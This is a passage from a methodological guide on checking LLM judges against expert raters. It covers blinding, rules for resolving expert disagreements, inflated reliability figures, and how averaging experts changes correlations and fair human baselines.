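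Removing a generator's name doesn't blind raters who can recognise its images. Image generators often have a house style, such as a particular glow on skin or a favourite colour palette, and some always produce images of the same size or leave a watermark in the corner. Experts are the most likely to notice, because they have seen the most images. Morabito and colleagues likewise point out that an anonymous test of chatbots hides a model's identity only if people can't work it out from the output.

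A participant's condition can also show in the work being rated. In their acronym task, people who had read an inflated description submitted acronyms about twice as close to the chatbot's own wording as people who had read a deflated one. A rater good at recognizing chatbot prose might have noticed this, although the raters saw only the finished acronyms, not the conversations behind them.

Researchers can remove clues to which generator made an image, when those clues have nothing to do with quality, by cropping out watermarks, deleting file names and saving every image in the same format. They have to keep the details that raters need to judge quality. Shrinking every image to the size of the smallest would hide which generator made it, but it would also hide malformed letters in the small print.

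Researchers can also test whether the blinding worked by asking raters, after all the scoring is done, to guess which generator produced each item. With four generators and equal numbers of items from each, blind guesses should be right about 25% of the time. A much higher rate may mean the blinding failed, but it can also occur if raters assume that the best images came from the most famous generator. If that generator really is the best, they will often guess correctly even if they recognised nothing and scored fairly.

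Judges may also recognise styles, including their own, and leaving the generator's name out of the prompt can't prevent this. Morabito and colleagues consider it an open question whether naming the model would shift a judge's scores the way their descriptions shifted people's opinions. Researchers could easily test this by giving a judge the same image twice under two different names, which they can't do with an expert who remembers the first time.

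## What happens when two experts' scores diverge?

Two experts who score separately will sometimes give the same item very different scores, but the researchers still need one reference score to compare with the judge's. They can average the two scores, or they can use arbitration, in which a third expert helps settle any large disagreement. Testing agencies call this adjudication or score resolution. They have used it on essays for decades, and most of the evidence about it comes from them.

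Arbitration can correct a careless score, but when experts simply differ in opinion, one popular form of it does worse than averaging their scores. Arbitration can also make inconsistent experts look consistent.

### The parts of an arbitration rule

Researchers who write an arbitration rule have to decide what triggers it, what the third expert sees, and how to form the final score.

A third rater usually scores the response if the two scores differ by more than one point. For rubrics with several criteria, Pearson's *Scoring Setup*, a guide to the company's scoring software, describes two other triggers. A testing programme can count the criteria on which the scores differ by more than a point, or it can compare the totals. If one rater gives a response 4, 4, 4 and 4 and another gives it 3, 2, 2 and 2, the totals differ by 7, so a threshold of 5 would send the response to a third rater.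 The trigger can also depend on the stakes. An exam board may use a third rater only for essays that one reader passes and the other fails.

The third expert can work blind or can see the two earlier scores. Seeing a 2 and a 4 would probably anchor the third expert and make a 1 unlikely. Even without seeing the scores, an expert who receives only disputed items knows that each one is contentious. One of Pearson's settings avoids both problems by having three raters read every response, with the third reading it blind in the ordinary queue. This takes 50% more readings than double scoring.

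Before anyone added anchors to the rubric, the proofreader gave the concert poster with the misspelled sponsor a 2 and the promoter gave it a 4. The table shows how to calculate the final score if a third expert gives it a 4 or a 3.

| Rule | Final score | If the third score is 4 | If the third score is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two | Average of the original scores, with no third expert | 3 | 3 |
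| Parity | Average of all three scores | 3.33 | 3 |
| Tertium quid | Average of the third score and the nearer original | 4 | 2.5 or 3.5 |
| Replacement | The third score alone | 4 | 3 |
| Median | The middle score of the three | 4 | 3 |
| Discussion | Whatever the experts agree on | Probably 2, 3 or 4 | Probably 2, 3 or 4 |

The tertium quid rule (Latin for "a third something") doesn't determine a result when the third score falls exactly halfway between the other two, so its users need a tie-break. Competitive jump rope averages the closest two of three judges' scores, and IJRU's *Score calculations and results* breaks such ties in the athlete's favor by averaging the two higher scores. Under that tie-break, the poster would score 3.5.

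If posters needed 3.5 to pass, this one would fail under parity and pass under replacement with the same three scores. Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four rules that were common among American testing agencies and found that the choice of rule could change the percentage of papers that passed. It also changed the reliability of the final scores, and for some rules the higher reliability was artificial.

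### How the threshold sets the workload

Suppose that each expert's error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a continuous scale. Both experts contribute error to the gap between their scores, so the gap has a standard deviation of

0.6 × √2 = 0.85 points

If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 24% of pairs will differ by more than one point. In a study of 200 items, that sends 48 of them to a third expert. The number is very sensitive to the threshold:

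| Trigger: a gap of more than | Share of items disputed | Out of 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 56% | 111 |
| 1 point | 24% | 48 |
| 1.5 points | 8% | 15 |
| 2 points | 2% | 4 |

Experts who must give whole numbers will trigger the one-point rule less often. Opinions of 2.6 and 3.7 differ by more than a point, but the experts would write down 3 and 4. If the true scores are spread evenly between the whole numbers, only about 9% of pairs will be two or more points apart.

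A threshold that suits two experts may not suit a larger panel, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen as the panel grows. With the same rater error, the average gap is 0.68 points for two experts, 1.02 for three and 1.85 for ten. *Evaluating large language models in patient education on facial plastic surgery* (2025), a protocol for rating chatbot answers, has ten surgeons discuss their scores if any of them differ by more than two points in a category, so one surgeon with an unusual view can trigger a discussion among all ten.

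### Does the third score make the result more accurate?

If each expert's score is the true score plus a random error, and the errors are normal, independent and equally large on average, then the mean of the two scores is exactly as accurate when the experts disagree as when they agree. If one expert gives a 2 and the other a 4, and nothing else is known, the most likely true score is 3, with one expert a point too low and the other a point too high. For the 4 to be exactly right, the other expert must have been off by two points, and one two-point error is less likely than two one-point errors.

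Tertium quid works badly here because it always averages the third expert's score with only the nearer of the two original scores. Suppose the poster's true score is 3. If the third expert gives it 3.1, the nearer score is the 4, and the final score is 3.55. If the third expert gives it 2.9, the final score is 2.45. A difference of 0.2 in the third score moves the result by 1.1, and neither result is close to 3.

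Visagie and Lombard (2019) worked out the mathematics of this rule in *On the Conditional Distribution of the Mean of the Two Closest*. Laboratories use the rule when measuring the ash content of coal. A chemist takes two measurements and, if they differ too much, takes a third and averages it with the nearer of the first two. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, the averages produced this way have a distribution with two peaks, one on each side of the true value.

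It is possible to calculate how much this matters. With the same rater error of 0.6 and a trigger of one point, these are the typical errors (standard deviations) that remain on the disputed items if the third expert works blind:

| Rule | Typical error on disputed items |
|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.60 points |
| Tertium quid | 0.58 points |
| Median | 0.46 points |
| Mean of the two | 0.42 points |
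| Parity | 0.35 points |

So tertium quid uses three experts and produces a score barely better than one expert's. Parity does best because it keeps all the information. But under this model, parity would reduce error just as much if the researchers gave a third score to 48 items picked at random instead of the disputed ones.

Statisticians have studied a similar problem. In 1952 Lieblein analyzed the average of the closest two out of three measurements, a method chemists liked because it seems to throw out the bad one. Stefanski and Meredith (1986), in *Robust estimation of location in samples of size three*, cite this work and an earlier paper by Seth as showing that the median varies less than the average of the closest two if errors are normal. If a single measurement has an error variance of 100, the average of the closest two has a variance of about 64, the median about 45, and the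 average of all three 33. Averaging just two measurements gives 50, which is better than taking a third and discarding the one furthest from the others.

### When arbitration does help

However, tertium quid and the median can do better than parity when large gaps come from slips. Suppose an expert means to give a poster a 4 but clicks on 1, while the other expert and the third both give it a 4. The mean of the two original scores is 2.5 and parity gives 3, but tertium quid and the median both give the intended 4. Stefanski and Meredith also give an example, with some contaminated measurements, in which the average of the closest two beats the median.

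Very large errors can have this effect even when they aren't slips. Visagie and Lombard found that the two humps merge into one, centred on the true value, if errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which extreme errors are more common than in a normal one. The Laplace distribution fitted duplicate measurements from 199 batches of coal somewhat better than the normal did, but they didn't think one data set was enough to decide between the two.

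Researchers who work with human experts can more easily find out why scores diverge, because they can ask. After saving the separate scores, they can show each expert the disputed items again and ask whether the score is what the expert intended. If the expert misclicked or overlooked the date on the poster, correcting the score is right. If both experts stand by their scores, the disagreement is probably a real difference of opinion, and averaging is safer.

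Arbitration matters most when someone depends on the score of a particular item. A student can fail an exam because of one reader's slip, even if the exam is accurate on average. A similar concern applies to benchmarks that publish a human label for every video for others to reuse. A researcher who only wants a correlation over 200 items needs arbitration much less, since a few slips will usually only lower the correlation a little.

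### What happened when Pennsylvania tried it

*Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays* (Hill, 2001) used unusually good data to test whether arbitration improves real scores. More than 1,500 students in Pennsylvania each wrote four essays, and two separate teams of three scorers marked every essay on five criteria. Hill could therefore apply an arbitration rule within each team and check whether the two teams' final scores moved closer together, as they should if arbitration removes error.

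The strictest rule required a third score whenever two scorers differed on any criterion, which happened for 79% of the essays. The correlation between the teams was 0.85 both with this rule and without any arbitration. The average difference between the teams' totals, on a 40-point scale, fell from 2.6 to 2.5, and the share of essays that one team passed and the other failed fell from 14.0% to 13.3%.

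Arbitration did raise the share of essays on which the teams' totals were within two points of each other, from 56% to 68%. Some of that rise occurred because arbitration nearly always produced even totals, which made close matches more common. When Hill rounded the odd totals in the unarbitrated data up to even ones, the 56% became 64%.

Hill then tried rules that rescored only essays near the pass mark, and applied them to students' combined results on three essays. The two teams disagreed on whether to pass 146 of the 1,719 students under the best rule and 150 under the worst. Using three essays instead of one made far more difference, cutting such disagreements from 12–18% to 8–9%. For a judge study with a limited budget, more items or more independent scores are probably a better first use of money than arbitration.

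### Settling it by discussion

Experts can also discuss a disagreement, so each can point out what the other missed. *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment* (Lindhardsen, 2020) describes an earlier experiment by Johnson and colleagues that compared scores reached through discussion with those of an expert committee. These scores were about as accurate as simple averages, and slightly more accurate for content and organisation.

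When two experts settle a score by discussion, the more forceful one may win. Lindhardsen recorded ten pairs of experienced raters in Denmark, where examiners routinely settle marks this way. Each rater in a pair scored the same 15 English essays separately on a 10-point scale, and then the two met to agree on final scores. The raters initially disagreed on 80 of the 150 essays, and on 65 of those the agreed score was closer to one rater's original score than to the other's. Most of this was unavoidable, because the raters were usually one point apart and the scale had no half points. But in some pairs, one rater prevailed much more often. In one pair, the agreed score was closer to one rater's original on nine essays and to her partner's on one.

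Raters didn't seem to prevail by talking more, since in six of the ten pairs the rater whose scores prevailed more often was the quieter one. In 95% of the disputed cases, the raters considered the agreed score more accurate than their own, but Lindhardsen points out that they assess this way for a living and may have wanted to defend the process.

When experts discuss their scores, they often settle on one close to the average. For the European Union's Marie Curie research grants, experts score each proposal alone and then agree on a consensus score. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that the consensus differed from the average of the individual scores by 10 or more points in only 1.5% of cases.

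### How a university inflated its reliability

Arbitration does the most damage when researchers calculate reliability afterwards. *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability* (Szafran, 2017) documents a case at an American university given the pseudonym Grand Plains.

To find out how well its students wrote, the university had six trained faculty members score a random sample of 113 assignments on five criteria from 0 to 4. Two people scored each assignment independently. If they differed by more than one point on a criterion, a third person scored the assignment on that criterion only. The final score was then the average of the two closest scores, or of all three if the third was within a point of both originals. Between 11% and 16% of the assignments needed a third score, depending on the criterion.

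The university then calculated the intraclass correlation, the reliability measure used in the ChartSync study, after replacing the outlying scores with the third person's. It reported values from 0.56 to 0.75, which looked respectable for a first attempt at assessing a new curriculum. Szafran recalculated the correlation from the original pairs of scores and found that the actual values ranged from 0.09 to 0.47.

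A second panel of six other faculty members had scored 132 assignments from different courses, using the same five criteria and a sixth for visual aids. It followed the same arbitration rule but had far fewer disputes, between 4% and 7%.

| Criterion | First panel, original scores | First panel, after replacement | Second panel, original scores | Second panel, after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
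| Audience, context and purpose | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Content development | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Sources and evidence | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Organisation and presentation | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Syntax and mechanics | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Visual aids | – | – | 0.86 | 0.91 |

On the five shared criteria, the panels' real reliabilities averaged 0.31 and 0.75, so the first panel's scores were mostly noise. After replacement, the averages were 0.67 and 0.83, and a reader of the university's report would have thought the first panel was decent and the second somewhat better. Replacement raises a low reliability much more than a high one, so it is most misleading when the real reliability is low.

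Szafran also tried the procedure on random numbers. He generated 113 pairs with the same mean and spread as the university's scores, added a third random number whenever a pair differed by more than one, and discarded the outlier. Over ten runs, the reliability averaged 0.64, just below the average of 0.67 reported for the real panel.

Random numbers contain no true differences between items, but replacement can still raise their reliability to 0.64. For example, a random pair of 0 and 3 disagrees badly and has an average of 1.5, in the middle of the scale. If the third number is another 3 and replaces the 0, the two scores agree perfectly and their average is 3. Replacement makes the raters look closer together and the items look further apart, and both changes increase reliability.

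The low rate of disputes also didn't mean the scores were reliable. On "audience, context and purpose", 84% of the original pairs of scores were within a point, yet their reliability was 0.09. If most assignments deserve about the same score, two experts can come within a point on nearly all of them without being able to tell the better ones from the worse.

The two panels make a useful comparison because their rubric and training were similar. The students didn't differ significantly in age, test scores or grades. Members of the second panel recalled that, during training, a couple of colleagues had argued forcefully for their ratings, which led to a productive discussion of the criteria. Szafran thinks this may explain the difference but could not test it after the fact. A rubric's success in one study doesn't guarantee that raters in another will apply it reliably.

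Szafran mainly recommends reporting the reliability of the two original raters and, if money permits, having three people score everything. He quotes the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff: "The only publishable reliability is the one measured before the reconciliation of disagreements."

### Raters who learn to avoid disputes

Saving the original scores solves the calculation problem only if the arbitration rule hasn't already changed how people score. Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, describes testing programmes that retrain raters who are too often discrepant, and may dismiss them. These raters have a reason to guess what their partner will give. If a difference of more than one point on a 1-to-5 scale triggers arbitration, a 3 triggers it only when the partner gives a 1 or a 5, while a 1 triggers it when the partner gives a 3, 4 or 5. A rater who is nervous about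 being discrepant can therefore lower the risk by giving a lot of 3s.

Linacre illustrated the effect with made-up scores for seven pieces of work, in which no two raters differed by more than one point on any piece. In a Rasch analysis, which estimates the quality of the work and the raters' use of the scale together, the scores appeared extraordinarily precise. The scale spanned about 40 logits, the model's unit of measurement, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7. Real programmes with this kind of rule have reported ranges above 30 logits.

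Linacre objects that each rating should add independent information about the work. If two raters always give the same score, the second adds no information. Pressure to agree can make ratings less independent, just as letting raters confer while they score can. The simplest protection is not to penalise experts for disagreeing with each other. If they need monitoring, it is better to check their scores on seeded items with settled scores.

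### Errors that a trigger can't catch

A gap between two scores is also a fairly crude way to detect anomalous ratings. Myford and Wolfe (2002), in *When raters disagree, then what*, examined scores from the April 1997 session of the Test of Spoken English, which sent discrepant ratings to a third rater. They compared this arbitration procedure with a fit analysis, which uses a statistical model to predict each rating and flags sets of ratings that stray far from the predictions. Arbitration often missed anomalies that the fit analysis could flag. Myford and Wolfe concluded that a testing programme still needs a way to resolve obvious disagreements, but can't rely on it for quality control.

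If both experts miss a wrong date on the poster, their scores will agree and no one will look at it again. Wind and Walker point out in *A Model-Data-Fit-Informed Approach to Score Resolution in Performance Assessments* that a strict rater and a lenient one may also disagree when both are judging sensibly. One of the Thai bar examiners averaged over 1.6 points below the other two. A one-point trigger would probably have sent many of that examiner's scores to arbitration because of a steady difference in severity, which the researchers could have corrected with a single adjustment.

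Wind and Walker simulated 5,000 students, each scored on four writing criteria by two of 50 simulated raters. For some students, one rater's scores followed the wrong pattern across the criteria. Arbitration triggered by a gap of two points or more left 70% to 82% of these students with scores that still didn't fit the statistical model. Using the model's fit statistics to choose which students to rescore and which raters to use left only 1% or 2%. This comparison favours the fit-based method, because the same kind of statistic was used to guide the rescoring and to evaluate the result. *Exploring the correspondence between traditional score resolution methods and person fit indices* (Wind and Walker, 2019) compared the two approaches on real scores from two writing assessments and found that they flagged many of the same essays, but not all. Resolving the disagreements improved the fit for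 most of the affected students.

Most judge studies are too small for this kind of modelling, but they can all examine a random sample of the items the experts agreed on, as well as the items they disagreed on.

### What recent evaluations do

Some recent evaluations of language models in medicine handle the reliability problem correctly. In *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* (2026), three researchers independently scored 150 answers to patients' questions without knowing which model had written them. The final score was the average of the three unless any two of their scores on a criterion differed by two points or more. In that case the researchers discussed the answer, and a fourth expert decided if they still couldn't agree. The study measured agreement from the original scores only, as Szafran recommends.

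*Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* (2026) had two pathologists score answers on a six-point scale. They discussed any gap of two points, and if they couldn't resolve it, a microbiologist assigned the final score (the replacement rule). They followed the same procedure whenever they disagreed about whether the diagnosis was right or the answer was unsafe, however small the gap in their other scores. This makes sense because a reader needs to know whether advice is dangerous, and an average of "safe" and "unsafe" doesn't show that.

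In *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation* (2026), the two experts discussed only decisions that needed a definite answer, such as whether the option marked correct was correct, with a senior specialist as the last resort. The study used their original ratings to measure reliability. This seems a good default for visual benchmarks too. Arbitration could settle whether a chart shows the right number, while scores for how good it looks could be averaged. Where three experts have already scored everything, as in Do and colleagues' audio description study, taking the median or the mean removes the need for a separate arbitration stage.

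### What arbitration does to the judge's correlation

Blind arbitration usually has little effect on the judge's correlation with expert scores, the figure that benchmark authors care about. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of one point, rater error is 0.6 as before, and a judge would correlate at 0.90 with the true scores. Its correlation with the average of two experts would be 0.83. Arbitrating every gap of more than a point by parity leaves the correlation at 0.83, and tertium quid lowers it to 0.82. But if the disputes come from experts' slips, a good rule will raise the correlation by removing those errors.

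Arbitration can inflate the judge's correlation with the expert panel if the third expert sees the judge's score and leans towards it. For example, a judge whose scores correlate at 0.50 with the true scores, and have the same mean and spread, would correlate at 0.46 with the average of two experts. If the arbitrator always picked the expert score closer to the judge's, the correlation would rise to 0.53, even with only 24% of items going to arbitration. Using the judge as the third rater would be circular in the same way.

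Dropping disputed items can do more than shrink the sample, because disagreements tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of items. In the Marie Curie data, proposals on which the experts initially disagreed received an average consensus score of 72.3, compared with 81.0 for the others. A benchmark that dropped its disputed items could lose many of its weak or ambiguous ones, on which the judge may also struggle.

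Arbitrating only part of a sample can also leave equally good responses with different scores. Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency* discusses state tests that double-score only 10% to 20% of responses and resolve the disagreements they find. One student's 0 becomes a 1 after a second reader and a supervisor look at it, while another student with an equally good answer keeps a 0 from a single reader. In a judge study, image generators could be treated unequally in the same way if most of the double-scored images came from one of them. Palermo prefers to treat every response the same way, for example by double-scoring all of them.

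Readers can work out most of these effects if a paper includes each expert's original scores alongside the final ones. The paper should also state what triggered arbitration, what share of items met that trigger, the formula for the final score and what the third expert could see. It should report the judge's correlation with the plain average of the original scores, with the arbitrated scores, and with the experts' scores once the disputed items are left out. If those figures are 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the choice of rule hardly matters. If they are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.82, the judge mostly does well on items that the experts found easy, and what the arbitrators saw becomes the most important detail in the study.

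## How is the correlation computed, and what does averaging the experts do to it?

Once every item has a reference score, researchers can correlate those scores with the judge's, usually with Pearson's r. Averaging more experts into each reference score raises the correlation even though the judge is no better. Researchers sometimes compare this raised figure with a human baseline that involves no averaging.

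### Pearson's r by hand

If x stands for the judge's scores and y for the reference scores, the formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two sets and Σ means adding up over all the items. The top is large when the judge and the experts place the same items above their averages and the same items below. The bottom measures how spread out the two sets of scores are, and keeps the result between -1 and 1.

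Suppose a judge and a panel score five edited charts from 0 to 100. The judge's scores average 60 and the experts' average 50.

| Chart | Judge | Experts | Judge minus 60 | Experts minus 50 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | -10 | -30 | 300 |
| B | 40 | 40 | -20 | -10 | 200 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 600 |

The products add up to 1,200. The squares of the judge's differences add up to 1,000 and those of the experts' to 2,000, so

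r = 1,200 / √(1,000 × 2,000) = 0.85

Subtracting the averages removes any constant difference in how generously the judge and the experts score, so r would still be 0.85 if the judge had scored every chart 10 points lower. Items far from the average count most. Chart E alone contributes half of the 1,200, and chart C contributes nothing.

Spearman's correlation replaces the scores with ranks and then applies the same formula. The judge and the experts rank charts C, D and E the same and swap only A and B, which gives 0.90. Kendall's correlation is based on how the judge and the experts order each pair of charts. Five charts make ten pairs, of which they order nine the same way and one the opposite way, so the result is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.80.

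Rank correlations suit scales whose steps may not be equal. In the ChartSync rubric, for example, a move from 0.25 to 0.5 may not represent the same improvement as a move from 0 to 0.25. However, rank correlations ignore how far apart the items are. Kendall's figure is also usually lower than Pearson's on the same data, so one study's Kendall figure shouldn't be compared with another's Pearson figure. For one set of scores, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, report correlations of 0.729 (Pearson), 0.715 (Spearman) and 0.606 (Kendall).

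### What averaging does

In the test-theory model described earlier, averaging *k* experts whose errors are unrelated leaves the true scores alone and divides the error variance by *k*. If a single expert has a reliability of R, the reliability of the average is

R / (R + (1 − R)/*k*) = *k*R / (1 + (*k* − 1)R)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. The average score from a panel of mediocre raters can be fairly reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had three people rate each of 60 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. A single rater's reliability was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for nuance, while the reliability of the three-rater average was 0.782 and 0.744.

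The judge's correlation with the panel follows from this. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the experts' errors, those errors add nothing, on average, to the top of Pearson's formula. They do widen the spread of the reference scores, which makes the bottom larger and r smaller. Averaging more experts shrinks that extra spread, and the result is

correlation with the panel's average = correlation with the true score × √(reliability of the average)

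So even a perfect judge would correlate at only 0.71 with one expert whose reliability is 0.5, but at 0.89 with the average of four such experts.

### A judge that beats pairs of experts but not one expert

If four experts each have a reliability of 0.5, each one correlates with the true score at √0.5, or about 0.71. A judge that correlates with the true score at 0.65 is therefore worse than any one of them.

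The average of the four experts' ratings has a reliability of (4 × 0.5)/(1 + 3 × 0.5), which is 0.8. The judge's correlation with that average is 0.65 × √0.8, or 0.58. Two experts correlate with each other at only 0.50, because both of their ratings contain error. Replacing the judge with an expert would improve the scores, but a paper that reported 0.58 beside 0.50 would seem to show that the judge agrees with experts better than they agree with each other.

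The comparison is unfair because the judge faces an average of four people and each expert faces just one. Giving both the same opponent removes the problem:

| Compared with | Judge | One expert |
|---|---|---|
| One other expert | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The average of three others | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| The average of four others | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| The true score | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The expert's correlation is higher in every row, and by the same ratio. Comparing figures within a row is fair, but comparing a figure in the left-hand column with one from a different row on the right is not very informative. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, which studies models that rate voice assistants, avoids this confusion by using one symbol for the average of the judge's correlations with each of three raters and another for the judge's correlation with the raters' average.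 The first is comparable to the correlations between pairs of raters.

All of these numbers assume that errors are independent. Suppose the experts' errors correlate at 0.5, as in the earlier example of raters who shared a dislike of crowded legends. The correlation between the panel and a judge without that dislike then drops from 0.58 to 0.51, while the correlation between one expert and the average of four others rises from 0.63 to 0.83. Even a like-for-like comparison would make the judge look much further behind the experts than it is. If the judge instead shares the panel's errors, for instance because the experts saw its scores before giving their own, the comparison would make it look better than it is.

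### Leave-one-out baselines

To compare the judge fairly with the experts, researchers usually leave out one expert at a time. With a panel of four, they correlate each expert's scores with the average of the other three experts' scores, then average the four correlations. They also correlate the judge's scores with the same four averages, so that the judge and the experts are compared against the same scores on the same items.

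If the researchers compared each expert with the average of all four experts rather than the other three, that average would include the expert's own errors, and the correlation in the worked example would be 0.79 instead of 0.61. This would give the experts an advantage over the judge, whose errors are not in the average.

*ImagenWorld*, the benchmark of image generation and editing mentioned earlier, used this procedure. Three annotators rated each image on four criteria. The researchers compared each annotator, and then the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the average of the other two annotators. These are the Spearman correlations:

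| Criterion | One annotator | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Coherence of the content | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Artifacts | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.72 |

On this evidence, the judge is at least as good as a typical annotator on three of the four criteria. It is worse at judging artifacts, such as gibberish text, warped edges and extra limbs, and the overall figure alone would not show this.

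Matching one annotator is a fairly modest standard, since the alternative to a judge is usually a panel. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of advertisements placed in chatbot answers, therefore also measured how many people it took to match its GPT-5 judge. The judge's ratings correlated better with the average of the other participants than those of 29 of 36 individuals did. The researchers then drew small groups of participants at random and correlated each group's average ratings with the average of everyone outside the group. Groups of about two people did as well as the judge. By the same measure, the judge in the worked example is equivalent to about three-quarters of an expert.

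Adding people to a group raised its correlation substantially, but averaging several models' scores helped only a little. The researchers suspect that models' errors are less independent than people's. If so, a panel of three model judges wouldn't replace a panel of three experts, even if each judge were as good as one expert.

### Sixteen managers and a low bar

Ozturk Birim and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge business advice written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check the judge, they had 16 practising managers rate ten pieces of advice from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including whether the advice respected the task's constraints and whether the managers agreed with it. They then correlated the judge's 40 scores with the managers' 40 average scores, the comparison warned against in the worked example, and got the 0.729 and 0.715 given above.

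For a human baseline, they took all 120 possible pairs of managers, whose Spearman correlations averaged just 0.158. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge aligns with the managers' overall opinion more consistently than any single manager aligns with another. (The closest pair in fact reached 0.88.)

The Spearman-Brown formula can roughly estimate a fair baseline. If one manager has a reliability of 0.158, the average of 16 has a reliability of about 0.75. A judge would then need a correlation of only 0.18 with the true score to beat the correlation between pairs of managers, far below the 0.40 that a single manager would have. One manager compared with the average of the 15 others should reach a correlation of about 0.34.

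The judge's 0.715 is still about twice that, so it probably followed the panel better than a typical manager did, but the reported comparison makes the ratio look like four and a half. The estimate is approximate because the formula is meant for Pearson correlations and the 40 scores come from just ten pieces of advice. The managers also gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, averaging between 4.45 and 4.66 on every criterion, so there was little variation for them to agree about.

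The correlations for the separate criteria are even less certain. The judge's Spearman correlation with the managers was 0.915 for the quality of the justification and 0.898 for respecting constraints, but 0.530 for whether the advice was practical to carry out. Each correlation was calculated from ten data points.

### Four annotators and 168 images

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, came much closer to a fair comparison. They studied image generators that write a plan before drawing and measured how the picture changed when they replaced the plan with other text. A vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored each image 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched a description of the right subject. Four annotators scored 168 of the images against the same description, without knowing which text had produced each image or the judge's score.

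The judge's scores correlated at 0.698 with the average of the four annotators' scores. Each annotator's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657. The judge has a slight advantage because it was compared with an average of four people, while each annotator was compared with an average of three. If the annotators' reliability is about 0.5, as these figures imply, the judge's correlation with an average of three would have been about 0.68, still higher than the best annotator's.

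The judge's lead looks smaller without averaging. On an agreement measure that penalises large gaps more heavily, the judge scored between 0.53 and 0.58 with each individual annotator, and pairs of annotators averaged 0.53. Xu and colleagues also point out that the judge's agreement with the annotators' majority vote, 0.73, was higher than that of any human pair. This comparison is unfair too, because a majority vote cancels errors much as an average does. The sample probably also helped the judge, since it contained equal numbers of images the judge had scored 0, 1 and 2.

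Xu and colleagues conclude that replacing the judge with a fifth human would not make the measurement more reliable, which seems about right for scoring individual images. They then had two annotators and the judge score images made from several kinds of text, using 40 new prompts. The judge scored images made from a short, correct description 0.38 points higher than those made from the generator's own plan, while the annotators scored them only 0.03 higher. The judge evidently had some preference that the annotators didn't share, and Xu and colleagues withdrew the claim that the description was better. A judge can therefore beat every annotator on correlation and still get the study's comparison wrong.

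### Correcting for rater error

Researchers can also estimate the judge's correlation with the true score directly, by running the earlier formula backwards:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the reference scores)

In the worked example, 0.58/√0.8 gives back the original 0.65. Spearman proposed this correction in 1904, and essay-scoring researchers use it routinely.

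*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an English test in which schoolchildren describe a picture. Two human raters' scores correlated at 0.823, and the scoring program's corrected correlation was 0.993, which implies an uncorrected correlation of about 0.90 with a single rater. One human rater's correlation with the true score would be √0.823, or 0.91, so the program seems to have predicted the true scores better than a person did. Casabianca and colleagues don't treat a high corrected correlation as sufficient. The measure they study starts from its square and subtracts penalties if the program's scores have the wrong average or spread.

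A corrected correlation is comparable only with another corrected correlation. In the worked example, the judge's corrected correlation is 0.65, while one expert's corrected correlation with the average of four others is 0.71. The expert's uncorrected figure is 0.63, so comparing it with the judge's 0.65 would wrongly make the judge look better than the expert.

The correction can also show that noisy ratings aren't the main problem. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested a model's estimates of how safe places look in images, using 3,669 human ratings. The researchers randomly split each image's raters into two halves and correlated the halves' averages. The result was 0.356, which implied a reliability of only 0.138 for a single rating. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, a perfect model could have reached a correlation of about 0.74 with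 the average ratings. The model tested reached 0.262, or 0.355 after correction. Although the raters were very inconsistent, the model's errors accounted for most of the gap between 0.262 and 1.

When reliability is close to zero, the correction becomes useless because it divides by a tiny and uncertain number. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares language-model judges with workers' ratings, estimated the reliability of its averages for each occupation at 0.093. This would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.30. But the interval for the underlying split-half correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, so the limit could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. An observed correlation of 0.2 would be corrected to 0.5 with the highest limit and to an impossible 1.4 with the lowest.

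*Measured or Real?* (2026) applied the correction to two measures computed from repeated training runs of an image classifier, separately for each of 100 types of image, and got impossible correlations, above 1, for 70 of them. When both measures came from the same run, their errors were also correlated, which the formula doesn't allow for, so the researchers took the two measures from different runs. The equivalent in a judge study is to make sure that only the item itself can push the judge's score and the experts' scores in the same direction.

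### Comparing correlations across studies

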